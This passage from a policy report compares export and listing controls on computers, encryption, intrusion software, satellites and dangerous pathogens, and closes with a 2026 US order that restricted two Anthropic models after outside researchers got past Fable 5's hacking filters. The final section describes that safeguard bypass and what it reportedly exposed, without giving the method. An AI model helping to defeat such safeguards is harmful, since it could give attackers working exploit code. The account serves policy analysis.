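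Nobody can say how much danger the delay prevented, partly because the government never defined the danger. In its 2000 testimony *Export Controls*, GAO said officials had yet to explain which security interests each speed limit protected. GAO also wanted a study of how the armed forces should respond if rivals used unlicensed computers to improve their weapons, but it later recorded that suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

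### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable, whereas computer speed limits were meant to keep rivals from doing certain calculations. American intelligence agencies did not want the rest of the world to have strong encryption, and for decades the government kept it on the United States Munitions List, the State Department's control list for weapons. The entry covered nearly any product "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

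The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the US Munitions List with the Commerce Control List. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence and could refuse one on very general grounds, and exporters could not challenge its decision in court. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, base its decision on specific reasons, and consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. Companies therefore worked hard to move their products from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List.

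The simplest way for companies to move mass-market encryption programs to the Commerce list was to weaken the encryption. A 1992 agreement with the software industry allowed the move if the programs used 40-bit keys and exchanged those keys using longer ones of at most 512 bits. Each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The State Department set out the conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

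Computers soon became fast enough to try every 40-bit key. In 1995 a French student used computers at several research institutes to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, which took about eight days. As online shopping grew, ordinary companies needed the stronger encryption that the rules reserved for banks and Americans.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list at the end of 1996, but the move did not loosen the rules much by itself. Many of the old conditions came with it, and Commerce still didn't have to consider whether foreign companies sold the same thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, from 2001, describes the steps that followed:

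| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Keys of any length if the product had "key recovery", a spare key through which the authorities could read messages. Keys of 56 bits without it, if the maker agreed to develop it within two years. |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to nearly every country, after one review and with no promise of key recovery. Stronger keys for insurers, health care and some others. |
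| January 2000 | Keys of any length to customers outside government in all but seven countries, after a technical review. Retail products could also go to governments. |

Part of the pressure came from the courts. Several people argued that requiring a licence to publish encryption code restricted free speech, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed. Other judges disagreed, and the rulings depended largely on whether judges saw code as expression or as a working device. The current argument over whether publishing model weights is speech goes back to these cases.

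### The flaws of 2015

The weakened encryption outlasted the rules that required it. Software companies had built the export versions into browsers and web servers so that Americans and foreigners could connect to the same sites. After 2000 the companies could have removed the weakened versions, but many kept them so that old programs would still work.

In March 2015 researchers from the French computing institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker able to intercept a connection could trick a modern browser and a website into using the old export-strength keys, which by then were cheap to break. In May an overlapping group announced Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. Many large websites were exposed, including the National Security Agency's, which had advised the State Department on encryption exports. Browser makers and website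 operators fixed the problem mainly by refusing the short keys.

Nobody has shown that criminals exploited either flaw on a large scale, so the known harm is mostly exposure to risk, including for the Americans whom the export rules were meant to protect. The policy was based on the assumption that weak encryption would remain a foreign problem, but the internet does not keep domestic and foreign products apart.

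There is still a reasonable case for the controls. The National Research Council concluded that their two main aims were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a way to monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run, but a few more years of reading important messages could have been valuable. The government also learned in detail how products worked, because companies had to explain them to get a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) argued in the agency's defence that the controls helped to protect Americans abroad from terrorism and crime, and that allied countries recognised the need for them. Intelligence successes are secret, so outsiders can't weigh these benefits against the costs, which are easier to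 see.

### A control on hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list to address a specific harm. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling governments software that could secretly take over a phone or laptop, and researchers had found evidence that repressive governments were using it against dissidents and journalists.

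The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or change data or to make a program run someone else's instructions. It controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology, meaning technical knowledge, for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. Someone who finds a flaw usually has to prove it is real by showing how an intruder could use it, then send the proof to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Companies also test their own networks with tools that imitate attacks. The entry defined software by what it did and did not mention whether the user had permission, although a researcher with permission may well do the same thing to a computer as a spy without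 it.

BIS made these worries worse in May 2015, when it proposed a rule to apply the entry in the United States. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused licences for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. Researchers pointed out that a licence could take weeks, while a company under attack needs help within hours. Under the deemed export rules, an American engineer might also have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

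BIS received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical, and that summer it said it would not go ahead with the rule as written. In 2016 the US government sought to renegotiate the entry with the other Wassenaar members. The entry was already affecting research in countries that had adopted it. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Japan in 2015, reportedly because moving the contestants' discoveries across borders was legally difficult.

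In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt the sharing of technology for disclosing flaws or responding to attacks. BIS published an American rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A new licence exception lets companies send these tools to most customers in most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover many government customers in countries such as China and Russia, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission.

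That last condition finally addressed the difference between researchers and spies. The amended rule is much better than the proposal, but it came more than eight years after the original entry, and commercial spyware spread widely in the meantime.

The entry had some effect in Europe. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had made Gamma's spyware, with selling surveillance software outside the European Union without the necessary licence. But the best-known spyware company of the period, NSO Group, was in Israel, and the Israeli government licensed its exports. In November 2021 BIS put NSO on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing a company is a blunt measure, but it avoids having to define spyware.

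### What carries over to AI models

Limits on computing power for AI are likely to become outdated as the MTOPS limits did. As chips get cheaper, a limit of 10²⁶ training operations will start to cover unremarkable models, as the old limits came to cover desktops. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a dangerous model may fall below the limit, as clusters of small computers did. Missing a dangerous model is worse for safety than covering an unremarkable one, and raising the limit to exclude unremarkable models would cause it to miss more dangerous ones.

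BIS seems to have learned from this in its abandoned control on model weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the control's computing threshold as adjustable. The control also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have relaxed automatically as open models improved. But this exemption was based on what people could already get, and an easily available model may still be harmful.

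A control list's usefulness also depends on how it measures computing power. In 2006 BIS stopped counting calculations on short numbers because including them overstated how well ordinary computers could do scientific work. AI models run largely on short numbers, so the 2006 formula, which suited nuclear simulations, would badly underrate an AI chip. Today's chip thresholds count short numbers again, but this measure may also fail if developers find a different way to train or run powerful models.

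Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption code, but much harder to create. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, while few companies have the chips to train a leading AI model. Regulators therefore have fewer companies to watch at first, but this advantage lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model.

The biggest difference is that many AI companies keep their best models on their own computers, and customers send in requests and get answers back. American inspectors had to ask China's permission to see an exported supercomputer, but a company that hosts a model can see how customers use it and can cut them off the same day. This control, which no seller of computers or encryption had, makes restrictions on hosted models easier to enforce than any of the older controls, and also easier to impose suddenly.

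The dispute over intrusion software is the closest parallel for people who test AI models by looking for prompts that defeat their safeguards. These testers often need to share working examples with a model's developer or with colleagues abroad. An entry covering "technology" for making a model produce dangerous output could easily apply to this work. The Wassenaar members took four years to add exemptions for disclosure and emergency response. Drafters of an entry for AI models could include both from the start.

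FREAK and Logjam are a more limited warning. Nvidia's slower chips for China, like 40-bit encryption, are weaker products designed to fall within an export limit, but a slow chip does not leave its owner open to attack. A closer comparison would be a model with reduced ability to find security flaws, sold to foreign customers who want to repair their own software. Americans use a lot of foreign software, so flaws left unrepaired abroad could hurt them too.

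Being able to amend a control list helps only if officials have the staff and the reasons to do it. The Militarily Critical Technologies List ended for lack of a few million dollars a year, and by then the licensing offices had learned to work without it. Officials did change the computer limits often, but mostly in response to what companies were selling or said they would soon sell, because nobody had written down what each limit was for. If officials list AI models again, they could record the harm each threshold is meant to prevent, such as help with making a biological weapon. They could then test models for that harm before deciding whether to raise, lower or drop the threshold.

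## What did listing do to satellite makers and pathogen laboratories?

Outsiders could mostly only guess what the old controls on computers and encryption achieved. There is better evidence about the effects of two other lists, because people counted the sales that American satellite makers lost and the papers that scientists published about anthrax and Ebola. The satellite list is an ordinary export control, but the pathogen list is unusual because it governs what laboratories do inside the country.

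### Why television satellites became munitions

According to The Space Review, the State Department controlled exports of all satellites until 1992. Over the next four years, presidents moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list in stages.

Congress moved satellites back to the munitions list in 1998. American companies had been launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and in 1996 one crashed moments after lift-off with an American-built satellite on board. American engineers helped review the failure. Members of Congress feared that their advice would help China build more reliable missiles, because rockets that carry satellites have a lot in common with those that carry warheads.

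From 1999 the new law put all satellites and their parts on the State Department's Munitions List and took away the President's power to remove them. Satellites were the only dual-use items that the law required officials to treat as weapons, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

A company that makes anything on the Munitions List has to register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. It needs a licence for nearly every export, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this requirement depends on what the item is, not on who will use it or why. American controls also applied to American parts in foreign products, so a French company that built a satellite with American components needed American permission to sell it to another country. No other country had such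 a rule for satellites, so a foreign manufacturer could avoid these controls by leaving out American parts.

### The lost sales

Foreign companies soon began to do that. The trade magazine Via Satellite reported in September 2000 that European firms were looking for suppliers within Europe. The French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, a reference to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the Munitions List. The Space Review puts Alcatel's market share at around 10 per cent in 1998 and over 20 per cent in 2004. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, European companies advertised that they were free of American controls and attracted customers and some of the best engineers.

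Estimates of the American market share all show a large fall, but they measure different things. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) uses figures from the Satellite Industry Association, Breaking Defense uses figures from CSIS, and Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* looks at orders for commercial communications satellites.

| Reported by | Share of what | Earlier | Later |
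|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | Satellite manufacturing | 61% in 2000 | 41% in 2005 |
| Breaking Defense | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
| Freethink | Commercial communications satellites ordered | About 80% in the late 1990s | About 50% in 2000 |

Estimates of the lost revenue vary even more. In a government study that CSIS describes, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year, because of licence refusals, restrictions and similar problems. The Space Review, relying partly on conversations with executives, estimated losses of $2.5 billion to $6 billion from 1999 to the mid-2000s. The Aerospace Industries Association claimed losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or nearly $2 billion a year, and about 9,000 jobs, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*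 (2012).

The association was lobbying to change the law, so its figure is probably too high. The government's figure is probably too low, because a customer who never asks an American company for a quote isn't counted as a lost sale.

The $2.35 billion was about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue, but 17 per cent of its foreign sales. Companies that sold mainly to the American government would have lost little. Boeing and Lockheed Martin also knew the arms rules from selling fighter jets and missiles. Small component makers, however, relied on exports for much of their business.

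### Other explanations for the decline

The listing changed around 1999, and a downturn in the satellite business in the early 2000s then reduced orders for everybody. The downturn could explain much of the lost revenue, but it does not so easily explain why American companies lost ground to European ones.

European companies were also improving, and an American share of 70 or 80 per cent would probably have shrunk under any export policy. A few contracts can noticeably shift the percentages in such a small market, so the sudden drop in 2000 may exaggerate the trend. Without an otherwise identical satellite industry that was not listed, it is hard to separate the effect of listing from these other causes.

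The "ITAR-free" satellites are the best evidence that the listing did real damage. A manufacturer would have little reason to advertise the absence of American parts unless customers disliked the rules that came with them. Some of the damage was also hard to reverse. One example is the star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. Fleeter, an American satellite executive, told Via Satellite in 2008 that he thought nobody would have developed their own if the United States had been a more open supplier, but that "everyone has learned."

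### Whether the satellite listing improved security

In their 2012 assessment, the Departments of Defense and State found "no noticeable benefit to national security" from keeping widely available satellites on the Munitions List. Other countries sold equivalent products with fewer restrictions. When buyers in other countries stopped using American parts, American officials also lost a way to see what those countries were building.

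The departments were not neutral, because the Obama administration was already trying to shorten the Munitions List. But the Defense Department had strong reasons to defend any control that protected its forces, and it wanted to keep some. The departments warned that a country with little experience in space could use ordinary commercial satellites for basic military communications or to jam other satellites. They therefore wanted to replace the munitions rules with Commerce Department licences rather than end export controls. They also wanted to keep military satellites, the most capable imaging satellites, and technical help with foreign launches on the Munitions List.

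Congress had originally worried about that last item, and the 1998 law handled it badly. The law required the American manufacturer to keep guarding a special table in Russia that had held the satellite, even after engineers had attached the satellite to the rocket. It did not require officials to monitor American engineers' discussions with Russians about modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The departments thought the engine talks were riskier, but the law applied to satellite launches.

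Congress repealed the 1998 requirement in January 2013. Commercial communications satellites left the munitions rules on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce.

### The list of dangerous organisms

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prohibited this. Police recovered the vials unopened from his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud for using a false letterhead.

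In 1996, Congress told the health department to list the biological agents that could seriously threaten public health. The first list of "select agents" had 42 entries, which officials picked from a list that the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls, had drawn up to stop the spread of biological weapons (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

At first, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received a listed agent. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people and killed five of them. When the FBI asked which laboratories had anthrax, the government's records were probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept the bacteria since before April 1997 had never had to register. Congress extended the rules to possession and use through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism act in 2002.

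A laboratory that wants to keep a listed organism now has to:

- register with the government and accept inspections
- name everyone who needs access and submit their fingerprints for a security check, which excludes people with serious criminal convictions, among others
- get approval for transfers, and report any theft, loss or accidental release
- write and follow plans for security, safety and emergencies

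Since the 2010s, laboratories holding any of 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, have faced stricter rules. They must put three physical barriers around the agents, install an intrusion alarm and keep assessing whether staff are suitable. Officials added these rules partly because the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters had apparently come from a federal laboratory, which would mean the threat came from an insider.

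Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers, a package that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. This record is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rules prevented any thefts. A thief could take a drop of bacteria too small for anyone to miss and grow more from it. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the original system, accepts that people with some training can isolate many of the listed organisms from nature.

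### What the rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. They counted papers, authors, collaborations and federal research dollars. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes serious infections but isn't on the list.

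Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, because the government spent far more on research into them. But each million dollars produced fewer papers:

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure gives a rough estimate of the extra rise for the listed organisms, about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

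Even these adjusted figures probably overstate how much the rules harmed research. A sudden, large increase in funding tends to pay for new buildings and staff before it produces papers, and *Klebsiella* research had no such increase. Morse points out that the analysis didn't account for the type of research. Work on vaccines and treatments can require expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Counting papers also misses any vaccine or drug that the money helped to produce.

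However, interviews suggest that some of the increase was real. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the research, said that scientists were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls, and had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting a new colleague into a high-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998 and now took six to nine months. She had also been waiting nine months for Germany to send a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army had its own additional rules, so the list was not responsible for all of this.

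According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), some of the feared effects did not appear. Scientists did not leave pathogen research in large numbers, and the work did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. New researchers joined, though turnover was higher than before.

The results on foreign collaboration are harder to interpret. Dias and colleagues found that Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign scientists after the laws. Collaboration on anthrax fell only for work that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria, the work the rules should have affected least. Scientists may have been avoiding the whole subject, or something other than the rules may have been responsible.

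Researchers mostly accepted the list itself. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents.

### From named organisms to dangerous experiments

The select agent rules control who has an organism but put far fewer limits on what a registered scientist may do with it. A scientist could follow every security rule and still make a virus spread more easily. Since 2012, officials have tried to address this danger with separate policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm.

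The 2012 policy combined the two approaches. It covered research on 15 named agents and toxins, but only if the work involved one of seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. Officials extended it to universities in 2014 and added a policy on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. In 2024 the White House merged the policies and greatly lengthened the list of agents and experiments that needed review. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens".

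The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, paused 40 projects that year. About half involved tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

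The replacement came in July 2026. In the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the White House describes it as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy covers any biological agent. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

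1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal might qualify, and their institution must certify the answer. If a proposal might qualify and an agency wants to fund it, the scientist and a committee at the institution write a full assessment of the risks and benefits. A single independent board then reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which scientists answered "no". Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

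This is a risk-specific rule with all six parts, and its evidence and checking are much stronger than those in California's SB 53. But private laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The policy also generally does not restrict purely computational work. Unless the project involved a foreign organisation or person of concern, a scientist could use an AI model to design a new virus without breaching the policy, and review would begin only when somebody proposed to make the virus.

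### The trouble with judging experiments

A laboratory might grow a flu virus alongside an antibody drug to see which mutations let the virus escape. Doctors need to know this before they rely on the drug. But any virus that survives is resistant to a treatment, which is the third outcome. Whether the government may fund the work then depends on whether the surviving virus "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and careful experts might disagree about that.

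ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, promises "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, doubts that and told reporters the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology has similar worries, and its strategy chief would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

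Detailed guidance might settle some of these cases, but the White House set inconsistent deadlines for it. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days, which ended in mid-November, and another gives them 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of updates for its researchers, still advised them to watch for agency guidance, and the research that NIH had paused was still on hold.

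### When a name is enough

The July policy leaves the select agent rules in force, so the United States now regulates both organisms and experiments, under two systems that fail in different ways.

| | Select agents rules | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a duty into force? | Having a listed organism or toxin | Planning an experiment with a dangerous likely outcome |
| How does a scientist know? | By checking a list | By predicting the result and its consequences |
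| Who has to comply? | Anyone with a listed agent | Scientists and institutions with federal funding |
| What can slip through? | A dangerous organism that isn't on the list | A privately funded experiment, or one that its author misjudges |

Engineered organisms widen the first gap. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the select agents rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but leave out shorter sequences that may be dangerous on their own. Moving a harmful gene from a listed bacterium into an unlisted one might create something that no entry covers. The list might also miss "mirror" organisms, which scientists could in theory build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because they would belong to no existing species. The July policy covers them by counting their creation among the harmful outcomes.

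Officials can add pathogens to the list, but it takes time. It took them until 2013 to add the virus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic. They also have to exclude harmless relatives, such as some weakened strains, one at a time.

A list of sequences may close part of the gap. NIH guidance issued in November 2026 will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. The supplier can compare an order with known dangerous sequences without guessing the customer's intent. A sequence that nobody has recognised as dangerous could still get through.

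Regulators still have good reasons to list pathogens by name. A laboratory manager or an inspector can look in a freezer and know whether the rules apply. If the police found unregistered plague bacteria in somebody's car today, prosecutors could charge that person with possession instead of relying on wire fraud.

A list is therefore easy to enforce when the danger comes from an identifiable thing. Smallpox is the clearest case, because it no longer circulates and nobody needs it for everyday work. Anthrax is harder to control with a list, since it lives in soil as well as in laboratories. A list works poorly when the danger depends on what people do with the thing. The law restricted communications satellites, which were mostly harmless, when the real worry was the advice that engineers gave to rocket builders.

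AI models pose both kinds of danger. A stolen copy of a model's weights is identifiable, although much easier to hide than a vial, and a rule about who may hold the weights could work somewhat like the smallpox entry. But whether the model helps a user break into a hospital's computers depends on the request and the developer's safeguards, and an inspector could not learn either from the model's name.

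## Can an export control do the work of a safety rule?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. No American law clearly lets officials take an unsafe AI model off the market, so the department used export law. The restrictions lasted 18 days and are the fullest test so far of whether a control designed for foreign trade can substitute for a rule about a specific risk.

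### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and came with filters that block requests related to hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, a British government institute and several outside groups helped its staff test the safeguards for thousands of hours. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to the company who said that US officials had approved the release.

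Within three days, researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but the two companies also compete. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

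At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement covered customers in allied countries, foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

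Anthropic's engineers then talked to officials almost daily. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day.

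### What an "is informed" letter does

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader restriction. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, named a product and barred nearly every foreigner from it.

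He cited two legal grounds. The first was the part of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies, which lets the department impose "interim controls" on technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

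Neither ground depended on the Commerce Control List. The list was little help because the administration had stopped enforcing its entry for model weights, and that entry did not cover people who only use a model.

The military intelligence ground fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also covered a Canadian lawyer and a Norwegian engineer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement in response. Officials could reply that a spy can open an account in Canada, but a spy can also borrow an American's account, which excluding foreigners would not prevent.

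### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. The question goes to one of the servers that run the model, the model produces an answer there, and the answer comes back. The lawyer never receives the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that export law might treat as the controlled item:

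- **The weights:** They are the clearest fit, because whoever holds them holds the technology. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would reach only Anthropic's foreign staff, including people it might need to repair the safeguards.
- **The answers:** In export law, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. An answer that helped somebody build a controlled hacking tool might count.
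- **Access to the running model:** This covers every foreign user, whatever they ask.

Lutnick needed the broadest of these readings because he restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. BIS had taken the opposite view for years, telling companies that using software remotely, like renting computing power, is not an export if the user never receives the software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

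The "deemed export" rule raises a further problem. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American engineer gives a French colleague in Texas the design of a controlled chip, the law treats the design as having gone to France. But the rule applies only if there is a release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

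The same essay draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Showing a foreign colleague controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving the colleague the object code is not, even though it can sometimes be reverse-engineered. A Fable 5 user gets less than the object code, since the program never reaches the user's computer.

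The government's best counterargument is that access to a model may be a slow way of handing over the technology. In a process called distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers, which could carry the original model's abilities to another country. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The risk of distillation is a good reason to limit users who send millions of questions, but not to treat one question from Toronto as an export.

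Anthropic's case also has a weakness. Export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. But it is awkward to argue both that users never receive the model and that it has been widely distributed.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written after Bloomberg had published the letter, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The objectors seem to have the stronger case on access, but no court has decided the question, and BIS left it open in its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

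### Two accounts of the danger

Officials gave several reasons for acting. Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence. Sacks said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Another told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. These reasons could all be true, but only Lutnick's has much to do with nationality, and they call for different remedies. A better filter would deal with the bypass, while strengthening the government's defences would take time whatever Anthropic did.

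Anthropic says the danger was minor. On 12 June it wrote that the bypass had revealed a few simple, known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published the day the controls ended, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them produced the same demonstration.

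Anthropic also explained why it did not consider every bypass serious. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, so someone who gets slightly past them tends to reach routine security work. A "universal" bypass, which would open up a whole class of dangerous abilities, is much worse, and the company said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

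According to Mayer Brown's summary of press reports, the bypass gave access to previously unknown flaws and working attack code, while Anthropic describes known flaws. A competent tester could settle this, but no independent laboratory seems to have published a test. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts had a higher opinion of the old filters than its letter implied. But this account of their opinion comes from Anthropic, which published it on the day the department restored its product.

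Anthropic's account of what the bypass exposed is better supported, because Anthropic named the comparison models and anyone with access to them could repeat the exercise. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also thinks officials overstated the risk. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to those of the United States, and that China recently announced programmes with effects like Mythos's. He questions what the ban denied China if it already has such tools.

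The harder question is whether a small bypass could lead to a larger one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. The company had warned that somebody would probably find a universal bypass eventually. An official who read Amazon's report on 12 June could not have known whether more work would turn a narrow bypass into a wider one. Pausing for a few days to find out would have been a reasonable precaution, whichever side was right about the particular flaws.

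### Who checked the decision

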